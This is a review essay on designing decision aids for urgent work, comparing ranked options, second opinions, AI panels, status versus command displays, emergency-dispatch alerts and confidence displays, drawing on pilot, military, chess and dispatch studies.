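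Sketching also caused errors. The one sketcher who took the poor eastern route chose each leg to avoid the nearest storm and never compared whole routes. Another went east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. In a flight from Oakland to Joliet, where a northern detour had tailwinds and a southern one had headwinds, four of the ten sketchers went south. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Nine of the ten pilots with the constraints version and all ten with the automatic version went north. In the fourth case, the version of the tool made no clear difference.

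The software saved some pilots a few minutes and a little fuel in an ordinary case, but it led some toward danger in an unusual one. Which design is better depends on how often the unusual case occurs. Avoiding a few severe thunderstorms would justify a great many eight-minute delays.

The evidence for the danger is weaker than its fame suggests. A longer account of the same experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, says that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but this was four pilots compared with one. If the design had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear about 30% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. The pilots' commentary, spoken aloud as they worked, is more convincing than the count because it shows how the suggestion affected their reasoning.

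The researchers then ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, which they describe in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. From the results of both groups, Smith, McCoy and Layton concluded in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997) that an early suggestion changes both how people assess the situation and how they compare solutions, and that a poor one can strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

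This is good evidence against showing one recommendation early, but it isn't evidence for showing several, because no version opened with a set of machine-made alternatives. Layton and colleagues proposed that design as a remedy. The software would show the best route of each kind, perhaps one north of the storm and one south, and having to choose would lead the pilot to check the weather data. They presented this as speculation and warned that people might fixate on the list and miss a better route or a flaw in the ones shown. Their pilots also had plenty of time. About half of the three-hour session was training, so the four cases could take more than 20 minutes each.

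### What ranking does to a list

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested lists in a simulated battle. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes the experiment in detail. Participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. One version of the aid listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, and left participants to evaluate them. The other three versions made recommendations by ranking all the possible pairings, ranking the top three, or giving a single best choice. The recommendations were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

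When the advice was right, every version of the aid improved accuracy, and the versions that narrowed the choice more improved it more. Correct recommendations also made decisions faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with the single best choice and with both kinds of ranked list, but not with the unranked information.

The full ranked list gave the most revealing result. A top three can mislead people by leaving out the right answer, but a ranked list of every possible pairing must contain it, and people still missed it. They probably read the top entry as a recommendation and gave the rest little attention, in which case a ranked list works much like a command display. The versions may have differed in more than the ranking, however. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo note that with unranked information, users still see the raw data and must work out for themselves how good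 each option is.

Wrong advice did more harm when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%, probably because people had less reason to look past the first row of the more accurate aid.

Removing the ranking would give up some of the speed and accuracy that people gained from correct advice. A compromise is to keep the recommendation and show the conditions that make it more or less reliable. *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* tested this with 17 people who had to redirect surveillance aircraft and other sensors, using an aid that was right 80% of the time. Wrong advice still lowered performance, but the added context recovered part of the loss. The aid could also let users choose what to sort by before the list appears, so that the top entry at least reflects their own priority. For example, a pilot could sort routes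 by fuel or by distance from the storm.

### Two sources of options

Having people add their own options to a machine's potentially misleading list can make performance worse. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people performed a simulated control task under different divisions of labor. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either did it alone. One plausible reason is that the person had to produce options and also review the computer's.

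The flight-planning tool avoided some of this duplication. Pilots who sketched a route decided which way to go, and the software calculated fuel and altitudes, which pilots do slowly and computers do well. So joint work seems more promising when the person and the software do different parts of it. This comparison is loose, though, because Layton and colleagues did not test pilots without any software.

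Endsley and Kaber also found that when the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and better situation awareness, meaning they knew more about what was going on, although overall performance improved only slightly. This casts some doubt on the view that choosing keeps people alert. Comparing options uses attention that could go to the situation, which may be a good reason to let the computer choose when someone has several emergencies on the screen.

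### Second opinions

A second opinion gives people a list of two answers, one from each adviser. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) had crowdworkers judge whether 20 movie reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the answer of an AI that was right on 15 of the 20. Some people also saw a judgment from another crowdworker, who had read the review without the AI's help. The researchers picked these peers by how often they agreed with the AI, which was about 77%, 51% or 30% of the time.

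In the first experiment, with 428 participants, second opinions reduced overreliance, and the effect grew from 0.26 to 0.44 standard deviations as the peers disagreed with the AI more. Underreliance also rose, people took longer to decide, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. With an aid that is right 75% of the time, each extra percentage point of underreliance cancels a three-point cut in overreliance, so a modest rise in underreliance was enough to offset the gain.

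The choice of peers explains much of this. A peer who agrees with the AI on 30% of the reviews disagrees on 14 of the 20. The AI was wrong on only five, so it was right in at least nine of those 14 disagreements. Lu and colleagues also saw frequent disagreement with correct advice as a key limit on the benefit. In a second experiment with 516 participants, the results were similar when the researchers said that the second opinion came from another AI, so people responded more to the opinion itself than to its supposed source.

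In a third experiment, 336 people worked on the same kind of task, and some of them could ask for a second opinion when they wanted one, more as a doctor consults a colleague. Among everyone with that option, overreliance still fell and underreliance still rose, but decisions no longer took extra time. Compared with similar participants who had no second opinions, people who asked at least once overrelied less without underrelying more, but only when the peer agreed with the AI fairly often. People who ask for help may be more careful to begin with, and matching them with similar participants may not fully remove that difference.

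For hurried work, an optional second opinion looks better than a mandatory one because it takes no extra time in the easy cases. But it depends on the person noticing that something is wrong, and a dispatcher who has no doubts about the first answer won't ask for a second.

### Panels and shared mistakes

Software can supply five opinions as easily as two. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 participants advice from panels of one, three or five AIs. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Each AI was right 70% of the time, and people alone would be right about 60–70% of the time.

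Panels of three AI advisers improved accuracy compared with a single AI, and panels of five brought no further gain. People relied too much on the panel when its members strongly agreed. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. The experimental conditions favored the design more than an emergency would, because participants recorded their own prediction first, then saw the advisers one at a time and had to answer a question about each explanation before moving on. A hurried person would be more likely to count how many advisers supported each answer.

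Counting votes works well only if the advisers make different mistakes. Suppose each adviser is right 70% of the time. In one version, their errors are independent. In the other, they all get the same 20% of cases wrong because they use the same faulty data, and their remaining errors are independent.

| | Independent errors | Shared faulty data |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser is right | 70% | 70% |
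| Majority of three is right | 78% | 77% |
| Majority of five is right | 84% | 79% |
| All three agree | 37% | 74% |
| All three are right, when they agree | 93% | 73% |

The last two rows show that agreement is fairly rare and strong evidence when advisers' errors are independent. When advisers share data, they agree twice as often, but their agreement is hardly better evidence than a single adviser's answer. Someone who sees three matching answers can't tell which case applies. The advisers in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment were variations on one model, trained on data from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared some errors. Commercial AI systems that learned from similar data may also share errors.

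This weakness is greater when a single program produces the whole list, because every option depends on the same assumptions. In the storm case, the software's top three routes could all have gone through the same gap and relied on the same forecast. Layton and colleagues proposed showing the best route of each kind, which would have put a western route on the list, but its fuel and weather figures would still have depended on that forecast.

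Hayes and colleagues had eighteen people from the US Army and Air Force use Weasel, software that lists possible enemy plans, on three battlefield scenarios. In one scenario, Weasel offered four plans but left out every plan in which the enemy defended all the approaches. The average quality of users' answers did not fall significantly in that scenario, but some users repeated the omission. The paper reports three such users in one place and five in another, compared with one person who made the same mistake when working by hand. Three of the five were experts, and four of the five had written their own list before seeing Weasel's, which suggests that some of them dropped a possibility they had already thought of.

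A missing option is harder to catch than a bad one, because a pilot can inspect a risky route on the map but can't see a plan the software never generated. Stating the assumptions behind the whole list at the top, such as "all routes assume the 1900 forecast," might help. A button for rejecting every option would at least remind people that they can. Neither would be hard to add, but neither has support from these experiments.

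### Experts who consider one option at a time

A more basic objection is that people who are good at urgent decisions don't choose from lists. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the recognition-primed decision model in the 1980s after interviewing fire commanders. In this model, an experienced commander recognizes a familiar type of fire, which brings a workable response to mind. The commander imagines carrying it out and acts if no problems come up. Otherwise, the commander adjusts the plan or thinks of another. The commander never compares two plans side by side. A screen with three ranked options would interrupt this process and replace it with a slower one.

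Some of the pilots' behavior fits the model. One looked at the radar in the first case and immediately decided to go north. He had the software find a northern route, remarked that it was about what he had in mind, checked it and accepted it. None of the 20 pilots using the constraints or automatic versions of the software worked out a detailed route on the other side of the storm. They evaluated one solution and stopped when it looked good enough.

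The model doesn't support showing a single machine recommendation either. An experienced commander's first idea deserves some trust because it comes from years of similar fires. If a recommendation appears before the commander has assessed the fire, it replaces that idea, and the commander then tests a plan based on the software's assumptions. Something like this seems to have happened to the pilots who started from the eastern route. If Klein is right, the aid should help experts recognize the situation and then test their own plans. Sketching with automatic fuel calculations helps with the testing. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) compared recommendations with support throughout the decision, using 32 professional pilots who had to divert flights.

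The objection also applies only to people with the relevant experience. Weasel significantly improved the work of users with intermediate training, bringing them close to the experts' level, but it did not significantly improve the experts' work. There were only five experts, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Still, the pattern makes sense, because someone who can't yet recognize the situation has no good first idea for a list to displace. Hayes and colleagues had also seen experts overlook possible enemy plans, often because they held on to an assumption after the facts had changed. An expert facing an unfamiliar emergency may be in the same position as a novice without knowing it.

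A commander can also test the first option on a list and keep the second in reserve, rather than compare them side by side. The second option should then differ from the first in the way that matters most. If a bridge might be closed, a useful fallback is a route that doesn't cross it, even if three other routes over the bridge are faster.

### More options than anyone can examine

Software has largely removed the limit on how many options a staff can produce. In the US Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments, machines produced many courses of action (plans for what a force should do next) in seconds. This moves the bottleneck from producing plans to examining them.

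An aid can quickly produce more plans than an officer has time to check. Suppose it produces 30 plans in ten seconds and the officer needs 20 seconds to check each one for an obvious flaw. Checking them all would take ten minutes, and comparing every pair would require 435 comparisons. If the decision window is 90 seconds, the officer has 80 seconds left after the plans appear, enough to check four. The officer will have to let the software pick those four, which means it will eliminate the other 26 before any person looks at them.

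On the ten-step scale of automation, this counts as narrowing the options to a few. The officer can't tell whether the best plan was among the 26 left out, or whether all 30 relied on the same mistaken belief about where the enemy is. Having a second program check the plans helps if it uses different data and assumptions. Otherwise it will tend to approve the same errors.

People can examine more before the emergency, when they have time. They can decide which measures the ranking should use, which risks should rule a plan out, and how much the remaining options must differ. During the emergency, they can concentrate on the facts that all the options depend on, since one phone call about a closed bridge may eliminate 20 plans at once. An exercise with planted errors could base an entire list on one false assumption and record how many people reject the whole list. Otherwise, someone who carefully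 picks the best of four unworkable plans would appear to be in charge.

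## Describing the situation without saying what to do

An aid can show the facts that any plan depends on instead of producing a plan. A status display might show a pilot where ice has formed on the aircraft, while a command display would show which power and flap settings to use. Sometimes only the wording differs. Software that screens calls to a crisis line could use the same calculation to attach either the flag "risk of violence" or the instruction "call the police".

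In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison distinguish status displays, which show the reasons for an action, from command displays, which don't. One screen can show both a command and the reasons for it. The naval system they describe has a panel that lists the next required action, such as jamming, beside a pointer showing that the aircraft is close enough for the action to work.

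A description can also imply a response. If the rule is to send the police only to people who may turn violent, "risk of violence" nearly determines whom to send. But the dispatcher still has to decide whether the risk is real, and people treat a description very differently from a recommendation.

### Why a wrong description may be easier to correct

To check a command, a person has to reason backward, working out what situation would justify it and then whether they are in that situation. Hutchins and colleagues take this point from earlier research by Andre and Wickens. They give the example of an officer deciding whether to fire on an aircraft, who would want a list of reasons before giving the order. A dispatcher who sees "risk of violence" can compare it directly with what the caller said, but one who sees "call the police" has to guess whether it was based on a threat, a weapon or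 a misheard word.

A description also leaves the choice of response to the dispatcher, which helps when the software has little information about the options. For example, the software might correctly flag a call but wrongly instruct the dispatcher to send police when the nearest officers are 40 minutes away and a mental health team is nearby. A dispatcher who has to choose the response is more likely to think of this than one who only has to approve it.

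Wrong descriptions still do harm, because people who believe them may respond in a way that fits the description but not the real situation. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) measured this with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid. Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid. The harm was especially large with the command display, and also when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

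Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable. Each group had only nine pilots, but they were handling a problem in flight, so the study is some of the most relevant evidence for work under time pressure.

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) compared flags with instructions. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 lay people to read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were supposed to choose the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or Black and whether it identified him as Muslim.

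Some participants worked without AI, and others saw the output of a language model. The researchers had trained one version to favor calling the police much more often for Black and Muslim men. The model's output appeared either as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The table shows how the man's identity changed the odds that participants would call the police. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

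| | No AI | Biased instructions | Biased flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, Black compared with white men | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Clinicians, Muslim men compared with no religion mentioned | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
| Lay people, Black compared with white men | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |
| Lay people, Muslim men compared with no religion mentioned | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

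Biased instructions shifted the choices of both groups, and clinical experience gave little protection. Biased flags produced no clear disparity. The evidence for a difference between instructions and flags is stronger for religion than for race. Judging from the published intervals, the difference for Black men could be due to chance when either group is considered alone.

Flags did so little harm because people mostly didn't act on them, which is less encouraging. An instruction to call the police multiplied the odds that participants would do so by 2.7 to 3.8. Among lay people, a flag had no clear effect even when it came from the unbiased model (odds ratio 1.18, interval 0.80 to 1.73). Only the clinicians responded as a designer would hope, giving some weight to flags from the unbiased model (1.57, 1.04 to 2.38) and none to flags from the biased one (0.87, 0.57 to 1.33). Adam and colleagues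 suggest that the biased model may have favored the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable.

This web experiment simulated the emergency in a few lines of text. Nobody's safety depended on the answers, and the researchers excluded anyone who finished in under five minutes, which removed the most hurried participants. A flag leaves more thinking to the person than an instruction does, so it probably looks better here than it would at a busy dispatch desk. The experiment measured disparities between groups of men, and it can't show how many individual decisions were right.

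### Showing the evidence for and against

An aid can also show the evidence for and against its description. The US Navy developed such displays after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, in a program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). The displays were for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who together decide whether an approaching aircraft is a threat.

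One panel listed the evidence for the current explanation of a contact, the evidence against it, and the assumptions an officer would have to accept to believe it. Treating an aircraft as a threat might mean assuming it was armed, for example, and seeing that assumption written down could prompt an officer to send a friendly aircraft to look. Hutchins and colleagues hoped the panel would keep officers from holding on to an early explanation when later facts suggested a different one.

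Other panels were for faster judgments. One plotted an aircraft's altitude and distance over time, along with the weapons ranges of both the aircraft and the ship. In earlier tests without these displays, crews under stress had misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending and had confused one contact with another. The plot showed them the flight path, so they no longer had to remember these details.

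In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) tested an early version of the system with eight expert Navy teams. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual equipment and two with the new displays added. In each scenario, many ambiguous contacts appeared in a short time. With the new displays, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not late, when the threats may have become obvious anyway. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They did not issue more warnings or illuminate more contacts with radar, steps that could provoke an aircraft with no hostile intent.

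The officers mostly used the panels they could read at a glance. They valued the panel of evidence when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. This fits an earlier analysis of how such officers assess a situation, in which 87% of their information exchanges involved matching what they saw to past experience and 12% building an explanation. Laying out both sides of the evidence seems to help with hard cases that are not also the most urgent.

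The test is limited evidence for status displays because Morrison and colleagues compared the new displays with older equipment, not with a command display, and could not measure what each panel contributed. They also did not report planting wrong threat assessments, so the results can't show whether officers would have caught one.

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes a more direct comparison. In its experiment, 140 crowdworkers sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, a task people could do alone with about 80% accuracy. After giving a first answer, participants got help from an AI in one of three roles. The Recommender named a category and highlighted the words for and against it. The Analyzer highlighted the words for and against every category and marked two as likely, without choosing between them. The Devil's Advocate argued against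 the participant's answer, even when the AI agreed with it.

The best role for the AI depended on its accuracy. When the AI was right 90% of the time, people did best with the Recommender. When it was right 65% of the time, they tended to do best with the Analyzer, though the difference from the Recommender was not statistically significant. At 65%, the Analyzer and the Devil's Advocate both reduced overreliance compared with the Recommender, but the Devil's Advocate increased underreliance, probably by making people doubt correct answers. Participants were also reluctant to keep working with the Devil's Advocate at either level of accuracy.

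Some of these results rest on very little data. An AI that is right 90% of the time is wrong on only two of 20 items, so each participant had two chances to overrely on it. "Overreliance" also has an unusual meaning here, because the Analyzer never recommended an answer. Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer on the items that the underlying AI got wrong, even when the AI had not favored that answer.

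Still, the general pattern is what simple arithmetic would predict. If *p* is the share of cases in which the aid is right, a command display produces more right answers than a status display when

*p* × (its advantage when the aid is right) > (1 − *p*) × (its disadvantage when the aid is wrong).

The table applies this to invented numbers.

| | Command display | Status display, unhurried | Status display, hurried |
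|---|---|---|---|
| People are right when the aid is right | 96% | 88% | 78% |
| People are right when the aid is wrong | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| Overall, with an aid that is right 65% of the time | 73% | 78% | 68% |
| Overall, with an aid that is right 90% of the time | 89% | 85% | 75% |
| Aid accuracy above which the command display does better | | 79% | 53% |

With these numbers, a command display can be the better choice even when the aid is far from perfect and people are unhurried. Hurry strengthens the case for commands because people have less time to turn a description into a response, but hurried people probably catch fewer wrong commands. If the 30% fell to 20%, the threshold in the last column would rise from 53% to about 63%.

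### Hints before the emergency

An aid takes up less of the time available for a decision if it starts describing the situation before anything has gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the 32 professional pilots who had to divert flights in a simulator. Their tool listed nearby airports in a table, with the runway, weather, flying time and remaining fuel for each. Eight pilots tested each of four versions. The simplest showed only the table, once an emergency had begun. Another added up to three recommended airports. A third showed the table throughout the flight, with possible problems such as a wet runway highlighted in yellow and red, but made no recommendations. The last combined highlights during normal flight with recommendations in an emergency.

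In one scenario, a power outage closed Hamburg's airport about an hour before landing. The tool's top recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative. But other flights bound for Hamburg would head there too, and Hanover was running out of room. The tool didn't account for traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table. They counted pilots as overreliant if they chose Hanover without considering traffic.

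| | No AI | Recommendations | Hints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Risk relative to no AI (95% confidence interval) | | 6 (0.92–39.18) | 4 (0.56–28.40) | 3 (0.39–23.07) |
| Avoided Hanover because of traffic | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Recommendations seem to have narrowed the pilots' thinking, much as an early suggestion did for some of the pilots in Layton, Smith and McCoy's study. The two pilots in this group who thought of traffic had both ignored the recommendations at first and reasoned for themselves.

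The confidence intervals are extremely wide, however. Even the one for recommendations just includes 1, the value for no effect, although a one-sided Fisher's exact test gave p = 0.02. The experiment also can't establish that hints are safer than recommendations. If the two were equally risky, chance would produce a gap at least as large as six pilots to four about 61% of the time.

The last row of the table makes the combined version look better. Two of the pilots without AI avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer, so only five of that group cited the traffic, the same number as with the combined version.

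Hints misled people as well. Berlin was a good choice, but its runways were slightly wet, and the tool marked this in red. Pilots without highlights dismissed the wet runways in a few words or did not mention them. Many of those who saw the red mark found it hard to ignore, even though they knew the runways were fine. "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good," one said, explaining why he had looked at Hanover. *Owning Decisions* (2024), a philosophical paper on AI decision support, argues that descriptive systems don't provide value-free information. Someone had to decide, for example, how wet a runway must be before the tool marks it red.

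Decision times did not differ significantly in the Hamburg scenario, which involved no time pressure. In a scenario of medium urgency, an engine failed soon after takeoff from Geneva. Pilots decided faster with each of the three AI versions than with the plain table, by 85 seconds with recommendations (95% confidence interval −4 to 174), 99 seconds with hints (10 to 188) and 119 seconds with both (30 to 208). Recommendations saved no more time than hints, apparently because pilots stopped to verify them.

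In the most urgent scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Pilots tended to consider only the first airport in the table and check whether anything ruled it out. They decided about as fast with the plain table as with recommendations alone or hints alone. Pilots given both recommendations and hints decided 82 seconds faster than those given recommendations alone, but the interval runs from −6 to 170 seconds, so there may be no difference. Many of the pilots given both had already picked Casablanca in case something urgent happened, and the recommendation confirmed their choice.

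Even in the versions without recommendations, the table listed the closest airport first, and that placement may have acted as a recommendation. The order was reasonable for a heart attack, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, although 14 said they would generally prefer Faro in Portugal. It could have been a poor default in an emergency where runway length or weather mattered more than distance.

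This scenario did not test whether pilots would catch a serious mistake. The researchers measured overreliance only in Hamburg, where nobody was in a hurry, so the experiment does not show whether hints still protect people under time pressure. Preparation also had limits. The aircraft moved during the several minutes it took to deal with the failed engine, so pilots had to reorient themselves. For Hamburg, they had prepared for the wrong kind of emergency, one that required a quick landing.

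The pilots cared more about getting an overview than an answer. Thirty of the 32 said the tool's main value was putting a lot of information in one place, which even the plain table did. One said that a crew could spend hours working through a decision but might have fuel for only half an hour. All the pilots accepted the idea of hints, while 11 rejected recommendations or found them unhelpful. Each pilot worked alone, though, and in an airliner a second pilot might have thought of the traffic.

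### When a correct command has a cost

A command can cause trouble later even when it is right. In *Should AI nudge you or tell you what to do*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 chess players from 55 countries play full games with different kinds of help. At critical moments, some got an action signal, which revealed the best move. Others got an attention signal, which indicated only that the moment was important. Players also played some games without AI.

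Players did better with either action signals or attention signals than with no help. Action signals improved the immediate move more than attention signals did, but players who received them made more mistakes and took longer to decide in the moves that followed. Attention signals led players to slow down and think, which improved both the immediate move and the later ones.

Poulidis and colleagues think that the revealed move interrupted players' thinking and left them less prepared for what came next. Another explanation is that the best move for a strong computer may lead to a position that a human can't handle. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out that a chess aid's move is optimal on the assumption that optimal moves follow, which the player may fail to find. If the first explanation is right, the aid should make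 players think. If the second is right, the aid could keep giving commands but choose moves that the player can follow up.

Following a command without understanding the situation matters most when the person still has work to do afterward. A collision-avoidance command deals with a danger that will be over within seconds, so a pilot loses little by not having analyzed it. But a paramedic who gives the right drug without understanding why the software suggested it may have to treat the patient for another 20 minutes. Poulidis and colleagues recommend action signals when speed is critical or people have little attention to spare, provided the signals are reliable.

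They also found that attention signals gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of action signals, while weaker players gained less and often needed more explicit help. This supports the objection that descriptions serve novices badly. Knowing that a moment is critical does little to help someone who can't find the right move. The lay people who made little use of even unbiased flags about violence may have had a similar problem. For novices, descriptions probably need to come with a short list of standard responses, as in the naval panel that paired each action with the reason for it.

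### When people ignore a flag

Chess is an easy test of attention signals because the computer is almost always right about which moments matter. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a harder test in real emergencies. In Copenhagen, software analyzed emergency calls and estimated every second whether the patient's heart had stopped. When it detected a likely cardiac arrest, it showed the dispatcher a conspicuous alert in a random half of cases and no alert in the rest. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

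The alerts made little difference. Among calls for confirmed cardiac arrests, dispatchers recognized 296 of 318 (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it. The 95% interval for the difference is about −2 to 7 percentage points. Dispatchers in both groups took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognize an arrest. Those who saw the alert recognized the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, and those who did not took 22 seconds from when it would have appeared.

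If the dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognized the 22 cardiac arrests they were alerted to but missed, and recognized the others about 20 seconds sooner. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers needed both a sensitive model and confidence in it. In hindsight, they thought they should have trained the dispatchers more.

Dispatchers had good reason to doubt the alerts, though, because about 82% were false. Following every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest. That would have raised the number of such dispatches by only 2.7%, which a service with ambulances to spare might accept. But this is a decision about how to use the whole fleet, so it makes little sense to leave it to each dispatcher during a call.

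The alerts also could have improved recognition only slightly in this trial, since dispatchers without them already recognized nine in ten of these arrests. The trial doesn't show that a command would have worked better. The alert already came with a prescribed response, so rewording it as "send the physician" would have added little information and left the rate of false alarms unchanged.

False alarms matter less when checking one is quick. Zhang and colleagues describe a pathology tool by Lindvall and colleagues that shows doctors suspicious regions of an image without labeling them as cancerous or not. Its designers set it to miss as little as possible, so it raises more false alarms. A pathologist can look at a region and move on, and if none of the regions contains a tumor, the rest of the image is probably clear too. A dispatcher with a frightened caller on the line can't dismiss a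 false alarm so easily.

Dispatchers do follow some flags. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two Swedish dispatch centers, covering 1,245 situations in which an ambulance became free while several low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button to compare them. In a random half of cases, the software then flagged the patient with the highest estimated risk. Dispatchers gave the ambulance to that patient 80.9% of the time when they could see the flag, compared with 54.0% when they could not.

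The mark also seems to have improved their choices. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient who later proved sickest, judged by vital signs and counting ties as correct, in 68.3% of situations with the mark and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%. The result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that a different random seed for filling in missing data could put it on either side of the threshold. Dispatchers who saw the mark also sent the ambulance sooner, after a median of 96 seconds instead of 202, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

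Differences in design could explain why dispatchers used the Swedish mark more. They requested it when they had to choose where to send an ambulance, while the Danish alert appeared without being requested, during a conversation. The Swedish mark was also directly relevant to that choice. With one ambulance and a few patients, "this patient is at highest risk" is close to "send it here," so the mark may have succeeded partly because it worked as a command display, although it was presented as a description.

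The Swedish dispatchers could disagree with the mark, and did so in about a fifth of cases. If they had always followed it, the ambulance would have gone to the sickest patient in an estimated 72.2% of situations, about four percentage points more than they achieved.

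## Showing how uncertain the machine is

About 82% of the cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen were false, but a dispatcher who knows this still can't tell whether the alert on the screen is one of them. If the aid showed how likely each alert was to be right, the dispatcher could act at once on the likely ones and question the caller further about the doubtful ones. This works only if the stated confidence is accurate, the dispatcher pays attention to it, and reading it takes less time than it saves.

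### Checking stated confidence against results

A program's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the program is right, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. A hospital can check this against past cases. If a program has named the likely cause of chest pain for 500 patients, and doctors have since established the true cause, the hospital can group the cases by stated confidence and count the right answers in each group.

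| Stated confidence | Patients | Right diagnoses | Actual success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% | 2 points |
| 70% | 100 | 66 | 66% | 4 points |
| 80% | 100 | 71 | 71% | 9 points |
| 90% | 200 | 164 | 82% | 8 points |

The program is overconfident, mostly at the top of its range. A common summary score, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights each group by its size:

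(100 × 2 + 100 × 4 + 100 × 9 + 200 × 8) / 500 = 6.2 percentage points.

Some of these gaps may be due to chance. Even a perfectly calibrated program could easily get from 72 to 88 right out of 100 patients given 80%, so the two-point gap in the top row means little. The eight-point gap in the bottom row is much harder to explain by chance, because that group has twice as many patients.

A useful confidence figure needs a low calibration error, and it also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The program was right for 359 of the 500 patients, or 72%. If it had stated 72% confidence for every patient, its calibration error would have been almost zero, but doctors could not have used the figure to tell doubtful diagnoses from safe ones.

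Many programs don't produce calibrated confidence on their own. Hullman, Wu and colleagues explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) that a neural network's raw scores for the possible answers add up to one, like probabilities, but may not match how often the answers are right. Designers can adjust the scores using past cases that the network did not train on.

They also have to choose how to present the result.

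| Display | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | "Right for 72% of patients" | Identical for every patient |
| Confidence in this case | "Heart attack, 60%" | The reader must decide what 60% calls for |
| Trend over time | "Down from 90% to 60% in two minutes" | Takes repeated glances |
| Verbal hedge | "Possibly a heart attack" | Readers interpret "possibly" differently |
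| Set of possible answers | "Heart attack or blood clot in the lung" | Hides which answer is likelier |

### Pilots and updated confidence

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots an aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Fifteen knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other 15 saw continually updated information about its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

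This experiment is the best evidence that confidence displays can help in urgent work. The participants were professional pilots, the danger developed as they flew, and the experiment measured stalls rather than how often pilots agreed with the aid. However, flying 28 approaches in a row gave them much more practice with the display than a pilot would get from meeting serious icing a few times in a career.

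An aid's stated confidence also influences people who have barely seen the evidence. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss had 41 students look for a target in simulated radar images that disappeared after one second. An aid then reported a target with 75%, 50% or 25% confidence. The researchers calibrated these figures by putting targets in 75%, 50% and 25% of the corresponding images. When a clear image contained no target, students still reported one 63% of the time if the aid reported 75% confidence, 26% if it reported 25% confidence and 36% without the aid.

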